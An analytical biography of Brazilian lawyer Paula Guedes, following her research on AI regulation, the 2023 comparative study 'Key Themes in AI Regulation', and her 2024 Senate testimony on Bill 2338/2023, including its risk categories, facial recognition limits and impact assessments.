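# Paula Guedes Fernandes da Silva: career and work on AI regulation in Brazil

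## Legal education and first research on technology law, 2013 to 2022

Paula Guedes Fernandes da Silva is a Brazilian lawyer and researcher who works on the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). She appears in the record of Brazil's proposed AI law because she co-wrote *Key Themes in AI Regulation* (Bioni, Garrote and Guedes, 2023), a comparison of AI rules around the world, and has spoken in the Senate for the Coalizão Direitos na Rede. The coalition is a network of more than 50 Brazilian civil society and academic organisations that defends digital rights. She co-wrote the comparison at Data Privacy Brasil, a coalition member that researches and teaches data protection and digital rights.

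She usually signs as Paula Guedes, but catalogues divide her surnames differently, so a search for any one surname will miss part of her work. The repository of Universidade Católica Portuguesa, where she did her graduate work, lists her paper on European AI regulation, *Inteligência Artificial na União Europeia* (2023), under Fernandes, but a footnote in the comparative study cites it under Da Silva.

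Brazil's Congress passed a general data protection law, the Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (LGPD), in 2018. Most of it took effect in September 2020, and a data protection authority, the ANPD, enforces it. The first AI bill to pass either house was Bill 21/2020, a short text consisting mostly of principles, which the Chamber of Deputies approved in September 2021. The Senate then appointed a commission of jurists to write a fuller text, which the commission delivered in December 2022. The Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, introduced it in May 2023 as Bill 2338/2023. The Senate passed an amended version on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber.

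### Law school in Rio

Guedes studied law at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio) from 2013 to 2018, with an emphasis on constitutional law and human rights. These dates, and most others for her early career, come from her professional profile, as reproduced in Deepenrich's *Paula Guedes*. The author note in the comparative study lists the same later degrees without dates. Guedes presumably supplied the information for both, so neither independently confirms the other.

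In July 2019, PUC-Rio's human rights centre gave her final paper an honourable mention in its prize for student monographs. The paper's title translates as "Limits to hate: analysis of restrictions on freedom of expression in cases of hate speech". The subject is hard in Brazilian law because the constitution protects free expression but also treats racism as a crime. In 2003 the Supreme Federal Tribunal, the country's highest court, let stand the conviction of a publisher of antisemitic books. After that ruling, it was hard to argue that the constitution protects all speech, but lawyers could still dispute where the limit falls and how a court should justify it.

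Her first jobs were in ordinary legal practice, and neither they nor her exchange studies involved technology, as far as the profile shows. From January to August 2016 she was on exchange at the University of Münster, where she took courses in English and German on subjects ranging from German law to the World Trade Organization. As an intern at the public defender's office of Rio de Janeiro state, from November 2016 to May 2017, she helped people who could not afford a lawyer and drafted their petitions. She then spent a year at Unimed-Rio, a medical cooperative, working on contracts, litigation and regulatory matters. From September 2018 to July 2019 she gave voluntary legal advice at Mawon, a Rio organisation that supports migrants.

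### Research in Rio, degrees in Porto

Guedes worked as a researcher at the Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade (ITS Rio), a research institute on law, technology and society, from August 2019 to August 2021. In 2019 she also began a two-year master's degree in international and European law at the Porto school of Universidade Católica Portuguesa, which awarded her a merit scholarship in both years.

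Between 2020 and 2022 she also took a postgraduate course in digital law that ITS Rio ran with the State University of Rio de Janeiro (UERJ). According to her profile, she also completed a distance-learning course in digital law at a school attached to the public prosecution service, and a postgraduate course in public and private law at Rio de Janeiro's school for judges. She is admitted to the bar in Brazil and Portugal.

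The master's mattered most for her later work. Guedes studied European Union law in Portugal while the EU was drafting its AI law, and did research for an institute in Rio at the same time. This combination helps explain why her first traceable paper on AI is about Europe. It was not unique to her, since Brazilian lawyers often do graduate work in Portugal, where the language is the same and the legal traditions are close.

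She started a doctorate at the same Porto school in 2021, in law and artificial intelligence according to a 2023 author note. In October 2021 she became an associate researcher on law and AI at the university's research centre on the future of law. She had also been a member of Legalite, the law and technology research centre at PUC-Rio, since May of that year.

It is less clear whether she has finished the doctorate. The profile that Deepenrich copied lists the degree as 2021 to 2025, but its heading still describes her as a PhD candidate. Its newest post is from August 2024, so 2025 was probably the year she expected to finish and does not establish that she received the degree that year.

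### The Lisbon paper of 2022

Guedes presented her paper on the EU at the Fórum Jurídico de Lisboa, an annual legal conference. The event took place on 27 June 2022, according to the university's research portal, which also gives the paper an English title, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Carlos Blanco de Morais, a Portuguese constitutional lawyer, and Gilmar Ferreira Mendes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Federal Tribunal, edited the proceedings, which were published in 2023 and include her 36-page paper. The conference draws much of Brazil's legal and political establishment, so her paper on European regulation had Brazilian readers too.

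The paper's subtitle translates as "ways to regulate the technology that already regulates us", presumably a reference to how automated systems already influence what people see, buy and qualify for. Fernandes takes both an ethical and a legal approach to the question of how law can regulate AI. She starts from the premise that AI brings many benefits but can also damage fundamental rights if it is not regulated.

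The argument then rests on a distinction between soft law and binding law. The comparative study of 2023 defines soft law as rules of conduct that have normative content but no formal binding force, citing page 589 of the Lisbon paper and an older American study of European integration. These rules take effect in practice because private actors regulate themselves. Ethical principles for AI are soft law in this sense, and Guedes places national AI strategies in the same early phase. Binding law, in her account, adds rights, minimum requirements for how systems operate, and other obligations.

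If a bank's software rejects a loan application, the applicant can complain that the bank has fallen short of transparency principles it signed, but the bank can reply that it is doing its best. An applicant with a statutory right to have the decision reviewed can go to a regulator or a court to enforce it. The LGPD, Brazil's data protection law, lets people request a review of decisions that are based solely on automated processing of their personal data and affect their interests. In that respect, it regulated some AI before any AI bill existed.

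Guedes describes a shift from the first kind of rule to the second, and the EU's history fits it well. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published an AI strategy in 2018. According to the Commission's *Abordagem europeia da inteligência artificial*, its stated aims were to make the EU a world-class centre for AI and to ensure that AI is human-centred and trustworthy. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission issued ethics guidelines with seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, transparency and accountability. Companies could choose whether to adopt them. A white paper in February 2020 then raised the option of legislation for high-risk uses, and in April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act.

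The proposal was for a binding law that would ban a few practices outright and put heavy duties on systems classed as high-risk. For some others, such as chatbots, it would require little more than telling people they were dealing with a machine, and it would leave most remaining uses alone. Lawyers call this risk-based regulation, because the duties grow with the risk a system poses in its context of use. When Guedes spoke in Lisbon, the proposal was fourteen months old and the EU's institutions were still negotiating it, so she was writing about a bill rather than the final Act, which came in 2024.

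The sequence from soft to binding holds only for rules written specifically for AI. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a binding law that restricts some fully automated decisions, began to apply in May 2018, before the ethics guidelines existed. The voluntary principles also served, in effect, as a first draft of the binding rules. Several of the 2019 requirements, including human oversight and transparency, reappeared in the 2021 proposal as legal duties for high-risk systems. This gives some support to people who defend soft law as a quick and easily revised way to learn what a statute should contain, although soft law does little for anyone harmed by a system in the meantime.

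Brazil's federal government published a national AI strategy in April 2021, which belongs to the soft phase. Bill 21/2020, which the Chamber approved five months later, is harder to place. It would have been binding, but so much of it consisted of principles that it would have given companies few specific duties. For the Brazilian debate, the more useful part of Guedes's distinction was arguably its list of what binding law should contain (requirements, rights and obligations), because a legislature could meet a demand for binding law alone by passing a text like Bill 21/2020.

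The Senate's commission of jurists had begun work in March 2022 and was still months from delivering its draft when the Lisbon forum met. There is no sign that the paper influenced the commission, and a conference paper not printed until 2023 was unlikely to do so. But the European proposal did influence the result. ITS Rio (2024), in a report published three years after Guedes left the institute, judged Bill 2338/2023 to be highly inspired by the EU's AI Act.

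In the same report, ITS Rio compares EU regulation to a tree whose branches make sense only together. The AI Act depends on other EU rules, including those on health, consumer protection and competition, so a country that copies the Act alone copies only part of the system. Guedes and her co-authors raised a related concern in 2023, when they cautioned against importing foreign law into Brazil uncritically.

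### From speech to data to AI

In four years Guedes went from a student paper on hate speech to a conference paper on AI regulation. The dated record suggests that she widened her field gradually rather than dropping one subject for another. The clearest link between the two subjects is a 2020 summer school on human rights on the internet, which the National Law University in Delhi ran with German partners and ITS Rio, her employer at the time. The programme covered hate speech and disinformation alongside data protection and AI.

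Guedes began working in data protection in June 2021, when she joined Data Privacy Brasil as a researcher and academic analyst, nine months after most of the LGPD had taken effect. She began her doctorate in law and AI within the year. In 2022 she also attended a summer school on AI and ethics that the Goethe-Institut, Germany's cultural institute, organised with the University of Bamberg. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists there worked on fairness, how to explain a system's decisions, who is responsible for them, and how to keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person who can check or overrule the machine.

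The sequence of her research may reflect a single interest applied to new subjects. The hate speech paper is about when the state may restrict a freedom to protect other people. The Lisbon paper, which lists "fundamental rights" among its keywords, is about how the state should restrict a technology for much the same reason. She may also have simply gone where the work was. The LGPD created a demand for people who understood data protection, and the European proposal and Bill 21/2020 did the same for AI a little later. Many Brazilian technology lawyers of her generation moved in the same direction. Both explanations could easily be true, though the first better explains why she approached AI through rights rather than through, for example, contracts or compliance, which she had also practised.

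In February 2022 Guedes joined a study group at the Legal Grounds Institute, where she worked until March 2023 on how different countries were writing new rules for digital services. The group used comparative law, whereas the Lisbon paper had dealt with one jurisdiction. She would soon apply the group's comparative method to AI bills from several continents.

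## Comparing AI laws at Data Privacy Brasil, 2021 to 2024

According to the copy of her profile on Deepenrich, Guedes worked at Data Privacy Brasil from June 2021 to November 2022 and again from April 2023 to April 2024, when she worked on the regulation of AI and online platforms. The organisation listed her as a researcher in 2023.

In July 2021, a month after joining Data Privacy Brasil, she took its course on impact reports, which set out how an organisation's use of personal data may affect people and how the organisation will limit the harm. In September 2022 she and the lawyer Marina Garrote published an article in the journal *PoliTICS* on why ethical principles are not enough to regulate AI, a theme similar to that of her Lisbon paper. The article's title proposes anti-racism and anti-discrimination as guides for a Brazilian law.

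### A comparison of more than twenty texts

Her main work from her second period is *Key Themes in AI Regulation*, which she wrote with Garrote and Bruno Bioni, the founding director of Data Privacy Brasil. It is part of a project called "Onde canta o sabIA". The name alludes to a famous poem about a homeland where the *sabiá*, a thrush, sings, and capitalizes IA, the Portuguese abbreviation for AI. The Luminate Foundation, the campaign group Eko and Germany's Heinrich Böll Stiftung funded the project.

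Bioni, Garrote and Guedes wanted to inform people following the AI bills in Congress and to find out how far Brazil's proposals matched those of other countries. In the Portuguese edition, *Temas centrais de regulação de IA* (2023), they describe the work, which takes sides, as a position paper.

According to a note in both editions, Garrote helped design the research and its method, and researched and wrote in May and June 2023, mainly on risk. Neither edition has a similar note for Bioni or Guedes. The chapter on generative AI discusses documents from September and October 2023, so Bioni and Guedes presumably wrote much of it, but the conclusions belong to all three.

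The paper compares five Brazilian bills and two texts on data protection with drafts, laws and guidelines from elsewhere. The foreign texts include the EU's AI Act in its competing versions, a Chilean bill, Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), several American bills, China's rules on generative AI, and recommendations from UNESCO and the OECD. Its authors picked the foreign proposals that Brazilian media covered most, to see whether legislators were copying them. Most therefore come from rich countries or international bodies. The authors acknowledge this imbalance and planned a later comparison with researchers from the rest of the world.

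They sorted the material by three themes (risk, impact assessments and generative AI), added a chapter on Brazil, and compared the texts in tables. The tables need checking against the laws. In the English edition, one table cites Article 24 of Bill 759/2023, which has only seven articles. The row rating Chile's bill repeats most of the chapter and article references from the row for Bill 2338/2023.

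### How duties follow risk

Brazil already has regulators for banking, health and other sectors, but Bioni and colleagues argue that it also needs a general AI law because the same harms recur across sectors. If a hiring tool and a credit model both treat Black applicants worse, two regulators must work out the same response separately, and a sector without an active regulator may get no response at all. A general law would set common duties and leave each regulator to adapt them. This argument works well for duties such as testing for bias, but less well for technical standards, where an aviation or medical regulator will probably know more than a new AI authority.

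Bill 2338/2023 scales duties to risk, as the EU proposal did, because a general law can't impose the same duties on everyone. The May 2023 text, the version analysed in the paper, requires an assessment of every system's level of risk before release. It prohibits uses of excessive risk, such as a government's disproportionate use of behaviour scores to decide who gets public services. High-risk uses, such as recruitment and medical diagnosis, are allowed if those responsible document the system, test its reliability, make its results explainable and carry out an impact assessment. All other uses fall into a residual category with lighter duties on transparency, security and bias.

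Canada's directive on automated decisions by federal departments sorts systems differently. Officials answer 48 questions about risk and 33 about measures to reduce it, and the answers place the system on one of four levels, ranging from brief, reversible effects to permanent ones. Decisions at the top two levels require human intervention.

Both schemes are risk-based, but the label leaves open who decides how much risk is acceptable. The authors borrow four models from the American legal scholar Margot Kaminski:

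- Officials calculate the probability and severity of harm and weigh them against the benefits, as in American health and safety regulation.
- The state requires an assessment before a project begins and publishes it for debate, as in American environmental law.
- Regulators score companies and activities, then concentrate inspections on the riskiest, as in Britain.
- Companies manage their own risks, with the state mostly recommending good practice or threatening to step in.

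AI proposals range from state command to self-regulation, with most somewhere in between. Chile's bill would require developers to get permission from a national commission before they start work. The risk framework of the US standards institute NIST is voluntary and lets each organisation choose how much risk to accept. The authors favour more public scrutiny, partly because Brazil already has environmental councils and public hearings. They also cite the 2008 financial crisis, which they blame on the capture of regulation and its enforcement.

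Bill 2338/2023 lists fourteen high-risk uses of AI and sets criteria for changing the list, because any such list will go out of date. The criteria the new authority would consider include how many people a system affects, whether they belong to a vulnerable group, whether the harm is reversible, and how hard the system is to inspect. For example, companion chatbots for teenagers are not on the list, but the authority could add them if they met the criteria. The EU proposal would have let the European Commission remove uses as well as add them, so the criteria also matter to companies seeking lighter duties.

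### Face recognition on a phone and in the street

The paper discusses police use of face recognition at some length. A phone that unlocks when it recognizes its owner's face uses similar technology, but the consequences are very different.

The phone compares one face with one stored record, at the owner's request. If it fails, the owner types a passcode. The bill doesn't prohibit this use, but the phone might still be high-risk, because the bill's list of high-risk systems includes "biometric identification systems" without further limits. Engineers usually reserve "identification" for picking one person out of many, and call the phone's task verification. On that reading the phone belongs in the residual category, though an authority could read the words more broadly. The bill's criteria don't give a clear answer either, because millions of people use such systems and the data are sensitive,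 but the likely harm is small and easy to reverse. Even in the residual category, the maker would have to protect the data and reduce bias.

When a police network compares every passer-by with a watchlist, nobody has asked to take part, and a false match may lead to an arrest. Bioni and colleagues cite research showing that errors especially affect groups that already face discrimination. Bill 2338/2023, which covers this use under excessive risk, would let police run continuous face recognition in public spaces only if a specific federal law provided for it and a judge authorised it in connection with an individual prosecution. The bill would also limit it to crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, searches for victims or missing people, and people caught in the act.

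The paper calls this a moratorium, because use could begin once the conditions were in place. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 banned real-time identification in public spaces, for companies as well as police. A shopping centre that scanned its visitors would have broken the Parliament's rule, but under the Brazilian bill its system would have been high-risk and lawful if the centre met the duties.

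The final AI Act dropped the Parliament's ban and lets police use real-time identification in listed exceptional cases, much as the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, had wanted. It also leaves simple verification out of its high-risk category for biometrics, so the phone does not fall into that category.

The paper infers from the bill's limits on biometric surveillance that it would prohibit predictive policing, the use of data to forecast crimes or offenders. This goes too far, because the bill's high-risk list, which the paper reproduces, includes systems that profile individuals to predict offences. The bill would therefore permit at least some predictive policing, subject to conditions.

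### Where rights come in

Regulating by risk alone can leave individuals without a remedy. A regulator might accept a benefits system that works well overall but wrongly refuses one applicant in a thousand. That applicant still needs a way to challenge the decision, which rights-based regulation provides.

Bill 2338/2023 combines the two approaches. People would have rights to information, explanation and non-discrimination whatever a system's level of risk. If a decision had legal or other significant effects on them, they could also contest it and ask for human intervention.

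Bioni, Garrote and Guedes call this reconciliation difficult and suggest two ways to judge whether a law has achieved it. One is to look at the prohibitions, which show where legislators have refused to trade off a right. The other is to see whether the law sets out people's rights before its risk categories, as the Brazilian bill does. The bill's provision that some rights apply at every level of risk is much better evidence than the order of its chapters, which seems weak.

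### Three tests for impact assessments

An algorithmic impact assessment documents a system's likely effects on people and their rights, along with measures to reduce harm. Bill 2338/2023 requires one for high-risk systems, with at least four stages: preparation, identifying risks, reducing them and monitoring the results. Assessors record how likely and severe each harm would be and must update the assessment throughout the system's life.

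The paper evaluates these assessments by whether the public can see them, whether affected people take part, and how wide a range of effects they cover.

The bill would require more public disclosure than data protection law does. Neither the LGPD nor its European counterpart requires an organisation to publish its impact report. The bill would make the conclusions public, subject to trade secrets, and create a public database of high-risk systems. A bill in Washington State would go further by having a review office post an agency's full report and take comments for at least 30 days before the agency could use the system. Under the proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act, companies would send only a summary to the Federal Trade Commission.

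The study calls most strongly for changes to the rules on participation. It argues that people likely to suffer harm know things about a system's effects that its developers don't, and that consultation must be able to change the outcome. The bill does not define who should take part, and according to one of the study's tables, it provides for participation only when an assessment is updated. The European Parliament's version of the AI Act gave representatives of affected groups six weeks to respond, but exempted smaller companies. The final Act kept a fundamental rights assessment for public bodies and some private users of high-risk systems, but dropped the compulsory consultation.

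The bill does worst on breadth. It concentrates on individual rights and, unlike UNESCO's recommendation, does not expressly include effects on work or the environment. For example, warehouse scheduling software might handle each worker's data lawfully and discriminate against nobody, but still give everyone worse hours. An assessment limited to individual rights could miss this.

The case for public, participatory assessments rests mainly on environmental law and arguments about fair procedure, and includes no measurements showing that such assessments prevent more harm than private ones. Companies could also object that publishing assessments discourages candour. Publishing only the conclusions partly meets this objection but makes the assessment harder for outsiders to check.

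### Why generative models strain the scheme

All of this depends on knowing what a system is for. A company that trains a large language model can't know whether its customers will use it to write recipes or to rank asylum claims, and the risks of those two uses are very different. The customers know how they will use the model, but they may have little information about the model itself.

Bill 2338/2023 mentions general-purpose AI without defining it. A supplier would have to state the system's intended purposes in its preliminary assessment, and the high-risk duties would apply if one of those purposes was on the bill's high-risk list. The European Parliament's version of the AI Act instead imposed duties on developers of foundation models, the large models on which others build, regardless of how those models would be used.

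Bioni and colleagues think risk-based regulation can work if legislators adapt it. They want developers to assess risks they could reasonably expect, even if the harm is not certain. The Brazilian bill already requires this for high-risk uses, and where the effects could be irreversible it requires assessors to consider even incomplete or speculative evidence. Bioni and colleagues also want a clearer division of duties along the supply chain. The bill recognises only suppliers and operators. The Parliament's text also covered importers, distributors and later suppliers, and called for the original developer to help customers manage risks for as long as it provided the model as a service.

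The Parliament wanted developers of general models to assess the risks that foreseeable uses posed to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy. The German legal scholar Philipp Hacker and colleagues had objected in print that, because a general model has countless foreseeable uses, this would in practice treat every such model as high-risk and make the models unworkable.

The three authors reply that these models already cause specific problems, including disinformation, discrimination and copyright disputes, and that this alone justifies assessing them. They also point out that, under the Parliament's text, the duties do not make the models high-risk. The reply justifies some duty to assess, but it doesn't answer the complaint about feasibility, since a different label makes the work no more feasible. The authors accept that cost might justify changing parts of the assessment.

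The final EU AI Act generally requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and inform the companies that build on them, with some exemptions for open-source models. Only developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must assess and reduce wide-ranging dangers. EU legislators thus accepted much of Hacker's point but kept the Parliament's idea that some duties should apply before anyone knows how a model will be used.

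### A Brazilian bill with European categories

The paper clearly favors Bill 2338/2023 over the other Brazilian bills. It was the only one of the five to divide AI into levels of risk and attach duties to them. The paper also praises the bill's attention to racism. Its definitions of direct and indirect discrimination come from the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which has had constitutional status in Brazil since 2022. Indirect discrimination matters for AI because a credit model with no data on race can still disadvantage Black applicants through their addresses. The paper also welcomes the bill's stricter duties on government, which would have to consult the public before using a high-risk system.

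Apart from the gaps in impact assessments, their main complaint is that the bill protects people from harmful systems but does little to help Brazil build better ones. They contrast it with Brazil's 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil da Internet, which has a chapter on the duties of public authorities and makes teaching responsible internet use part of the state's duty to educate. They would like a similar chapter on AI, with support for training and for diverse, open Brazilian datasets.

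The praise warrants some caution because Bioni sat on the commission of jurists that drafted the bill, a role omitted from his author note. The rival bills also set a low standard for comparison, since the word "risk" does not appear in two of them.

The authors warn about foreign law because Latin American countries have often imported European rules that were written for other societies. Brazil has deep racial and economic inequalities, and the authors fear that it will remain a source of cheap labour, data and raw materials for technology companies elsewhere. They don't object to borrowing rules that suit Brazil, but want the country to write its own where foreign rules don't fit. They are also wary of "interoperability", the aim of making national laws compatible, because the term can become a euphemism for copying foreign laws.

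This is in some tension with their approval of the bill's risk categories, which closely follow the EU's. The parts they identify as Brazilian are mostly the provisions on discrimination, government and participation. Their position is consistent if risk categories are a neutral framework that each country can fill with its own priorities. But their conclusion gives some reason to doubt that they are, because it warns that talk of risk-based regulation can strip rights and public oversight of their substance.

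The foreign half of the comparison soon became outdated. The authors cite a document dated 7 November 2023, and EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act the following month. Canada's AIDA lapsed in January 2025, when the suspension of Parliament ended all pending government bills. The authors had rated AIDA highly on all four of Kaminski's models. They relied on a government explanatory document because they believed the bill's text was unpublished, but it had been public since June 2022. President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, another of the texts compared, also in January 2025. Canada's directive on automated decisions did not depend on AIDA and remained in force after the bill lapsed.

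## Speaking for the coalition in the Senate, 2023 to 2024

Guedes left Data Privacy Brasil in April 2024. On 2 July she addressed senators as a researcher for the AI working group of the Coalizão Direitos na Rede. That is the earliest firm date for her role in the group, but she may have joined sooner, since Data Privacy Brasil belongs to it, according to ARTIGO 19's *AI Action Summit temas prioritários* (2025).

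The coalition uses the term "focal point" for a person who coordinates a working group and acts as its contact. In an August 2025 letter, Coalizão Direitos na Rede named Guedes as a consultant and, alongside Fernanda Rodrigues, as a focal point for AI. Senate transcripts from 2024 describe her only as a researcher and a representative, so it is unclear whether she was already a focal point then.

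Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) wrote the coalition's technical note on Bill 2338/2023 at LAPIN, a research group on internet policy. Another organisation, Me Representa, reviewed the note, which was published in August 2023. Paula Guedes is not named in the credits, but the note includes several of the points she later put to senators. Azevedo and colleagues welcome the bill's attempt to reconcile risk with fundamental rights and want more work on its treatment of facial recognition. They also criticise Bill 21/2020, under which people harmed by an AI system would have had to prove that the company was at fault. Guedes's testimony therefore mostly conveyed an existing coalition position, though she presumably chose many of the arguments and examples herself.

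### The hearing of 2 July 2024

In April 2024 Senator Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur for the Senate's version of the bill, presented a preliminary rewrite. It dropped the original list of high-risk uses and left regulators to decide which uses qualified. It also allowed autonomous weapons under certain forms of human control. On 9 May, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and five allied groups sent Gomes a marked-up copy asking him to restore most of the list and ban the weapons outright. His next draft, published on 18 June, restored a list and banned the weapons. The submission's influence is hard to judge because Gomes was hearing from many groups at once.

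Two weeks later, Guedes spoke by video to the temporary committee on AI and thanked Senator Alessandro Vieira for getting civil society speakers added to the hearing. Access was contentious, and Ação Educativa's *A importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) describes complaints that the committee was unrepresentative and opaque about its procedures.

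According to the official transcript, Senado Federal's *18ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), she began with the lack of a law, saying that broad principles and private codes of conduct were no longer enough to prevent harms AI was already causing. Her examples were discrimination, exclusion from essential services, disinformation, manipulation of children online and worsening working conditions. She gave no cases or statistics for them.

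Marcos Ferrari, who heads the telecom operators' association Conexis, argued for self-regulation at the same hearing. He said his industry can write a code in about four months, while some agency rules take more than two years to approve. Speed is an advantage when the technology changes so fast, but his examples, such as disaster alerts and caller identification, come from a sector that already has a strong regulator. They suggest that industry codes can work alongside binding law, which Guedes had not denied.

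### Whether regulation holds back innovation

Guedes called it a fallacy that the bill would hold back innovation, and compared the bill with Brazil's 1990 consumer code. She recalled that opponents had said the code would stop the country from advancing, but said that consumers now encounter fewer defective products that explode and that Brazil has not become backward.

The comparison shows that a country can impose duties on producers and still have a working industry. It is little help in judging what the code cost, because nobody can observe Brazil without it. An exploding product is also easy to recognise as defective, whereas a hiring model that treats women slightly worse may look normal until someone tests it. Duties on AI are therefore harder to define, but customers are also less likely to punish a bad product on their own. Jean Paul Neumann, speaking for the software industry association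 Assespro, used the same consumer code to make the opposite point, listing it among the laws that already reduce AI's risks.

Guedes also said the European Commission's impact assessment of the AI Act had found that only 5% to 15% of systems would be high-risk, and that their extra costs would be almost zero in sectors with existing duties and 5% to 10% in others. She did not say what the 5% to 10% was a percentage of.

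The Commission's figures broadly support her. It estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. For a high-risk system worth about €170,000, it expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, a total of roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value. But this excludes human oversight, which the Commission put at €5,000 to €8,000 a year for the system's user, and creating a quality management system from scratch, which consultants working for the Commission put at €193,000 to €330,000. For a startup with a single product, the quality management system could cost more than the product is worth. The estimates also concern the EU's 2021 proposal, and the Brazilian draft had a different high-risk list.

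Guedes said that anyone who thought the bill would hurt startups had certainly not looked at its section on support for small companies. Juliano Maranhão, a law professor at the University of São Paulo who had sat on the commission of jurists, thought the bill did too little to promote innovation. He told the committee that an earlier draft had eleven measures to promote AI and the June draft had three. These were mainly regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision, and support for small and medium-sized firms. He wanted public funds and partnerships large enough for Brazil to build major models of its own. Guedes would probably have agreed with some of this, since she and her co-authors had complained in 2023 that the bill did little to help Brazil develop better systems.

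### What she supported in the June draft

The working group supported the 18 June draft, with reservations. Guedes praised its risk-based duties, its bans and its basic rights for people affected by AI. She also welcomed its measures against direct and indirect discrimination, its extra duties for government and generative AI, and its provisions on work and sustainability. Under the draft, the ANPD would coordinate oversight with the regulators of each sector, and a council would include civil society.

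Some critics had said that a list of high-risk uses written into law would soon be obsolete. Guedes replied that the bill let regulators update it. This answers that objection but strengthens another. According to slides in the files of the Senado Federal, AI investments are long-term, so investors would face the risk that regulators might later reclassify a system. A law can't both keep the list up to date and promise that it won't change, but it can require consultation before each change, which would at least give companies some warning.

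The day before, at a Senado Federal hearing on risk classification, opponents had compared the bill's preliminary assessment to prior censorship. This is a serious charge in Brazil, where the 1988 constitution, adopted after two decades of military rule, prohibits censorship. Guedes answered that the assessment only measures a system's level of risk, which determines the duties that apply, and that it does not by itself stop anyone from developing or using AI.

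She was right about how the assessment works. The company does it without waiting for an official's permission, and if the system turns out to be prohibited, the prohibition stops it, not the assessment. The charge had more force against other parts of the draft, which treated large-scale content recommendation as high-risk and asked developers of general-purpose models to reduce risks to "the integrity of information". Guedes did not discuss the possibility that a cautious company might respond by suppressing lawful speech.

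She also said that people who feared governance duties so much must know that they were developing technology irresponsibly. This was a poor argument, because a company that develops technology responsibly can still worry about the cost of compliance, and a university professor had raised the same worry just before she spoke.

### Police cameras and credit scores

Guedes asked for two changes. The first was to remove the exceptions for public security and criminal justice from article 13, which banned real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. She argued that a law meant to fight discrimination cannot permit systems that demonstrably perpetuate it. She said the technology harmed Black people and residents of poor urban outskirts, and wasted public money because it didn't work well.

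In their May submission, Coalizão Direitos na Rede and its allies cite as evidence studies that found more errors for Black people, especially Black women. They also describe several cases of mistaken identity. In Bahia, police violently stopped a mother and son. In Sergipe, officers escorted an innocent football fan through a packed stadium, and the state then dropped the system. The coalition and its allies also cite research that estimated the money spent on Bahia's system could have bought 1,500 ambulances. They add an argument that Guedes did not use in July, which is that these cameras scan everyone who passes, including people the police are not looking for.

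The committee's chair, Carlos Viana, replied that the technology might improve and that the law should not stop a school or university using cameras to identify its own members. Improvement would somewhat weaken the case Guedes made, because engineers can reduce errors, but it would not answer the argument about mass scanning, since even a perfectly accurate system would scan everyone. His school example does not address her demand, which concerned policing and criminal justice. Gomes added that he had narrowed the provision while meeting a technical request from the Ministry of Justice, which suggests that the exceptions survived partly because the federal government wanted them.

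Her second demand was to put the assessment of people's creditworthiness back on the high-risk list. The bill's original text had included it, but the June draft left it out. Guedes argued that people need credit to exercise many other rights, that research had shown credit models could discriminate, and that the models use large amounts of personal data.

Viana said only that credit was a matter for the sector and that important discussions would follow over time. Under a high-risk label, banks could still have scored applicants, but they would have had added duties such as an impact assessment. A better objection to the label is that lenders already have to follow Central Bank rules and the LGPD, both of which Neumann mentioned among existing safeguards. Still, there seems to be good reason to want both the LGPD's right of review and an impact assessment, because the review helps one person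 after a refusal, while the assessment might reveal that a model disadvantages a whole group before the bank starts using it.

### The objections she left standing

Wagner Meira Júnior, a professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, thought the draft much better than the previous year's. But he doubted that anyone could apply some of its terms consistently. The draft required information to be "sufficient, adequate and intelligible", but an explanation that satisfies one person may mean nothing to another. He also saw conflicts that the bill did not clearly resolve, such as when explaining a system may expose personal data or a company's intellectual property.

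Meira Júnior's other main worry was that an assessment can soon become outdated, because developers may release new versions every day and users change their behaviour. He read article 32 as requiring developers to guarantee a system for up to ten years, and asked which version the guarantee would cover. Neumann read it as requiring ten years of documentation, which would be a much lighter duty. Because impact assessment was meant to be continuous, Meira Júnior feared that monitoring a system could cost far more than running it.

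Neumann, whose association has about 3,000 members, made a similar prediction about governance costs but offered no study to support it. He said large companies could afford to comply, while small ones might have to leave the market or avoid high-risk fields. He preferred general principles to detailed duties. He also guessed that more than 90% of the models used in Brazil come from third parties or are open-source, mostly from abroad. A Brazilian company may therefore have to answer for a model it did not build and cannot fully inspect.

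Guedes addressed some of this in her testimony. If few systems are high-risk, few need continuous assessment, and most small companies would face only light duties. But a small company whose only product is high-risk would still face the heavier ones, and the fixed costs in the European estimates suggest that Neumann's fear is realistic there. Guedes also did not say how often a changing system would need a new assessment, what would count as an adequate explanation, or how a company should deal with a foreign supplier. She spoke before Neumann and had no second turn, so she could not answer him directly.

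Vague terms are common in Brazilian law, and regulators and courts usually define them over time. Gomes made a similar point at the end of the hearing, noting that parts of the 1988 constitution still lacked implementing rules and that the Supreme Federal Tribunal was still settling disputes about them. This is a fair defence of passing an imperfect law, but it would not reassure a company that needs to know its duties next year.

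### The hearing of 3 December

Viana had hoped to hold the committee's vote two days after the July hearing, but it was delayed by five months. On the morning of 3 December, the day the committee was due to vote, Guedes spoke in person to the Senate's human rights committee. The vote was postponed again that day, to 5 December, as Congresso em Foco reported in *Comissão do Senado adia mais uma vez votação de regulação*.

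In her opening statement, recorded in Senado Federal's *51ª Reunião, Extraordinária, da Comissão Permanente de Direitos Humanos e Legislação Participativa* (2024), she described the bill as based on both risk and rights. She said this suited Brazil, whose constitution has a broad list of fundamental rights and can absorb more from human rights treaties. The bill gave rights to people affected by AI, "for now, at least", and named authorities to enforce them. Companies would first assess themselves, and the authorities would check afterwards.

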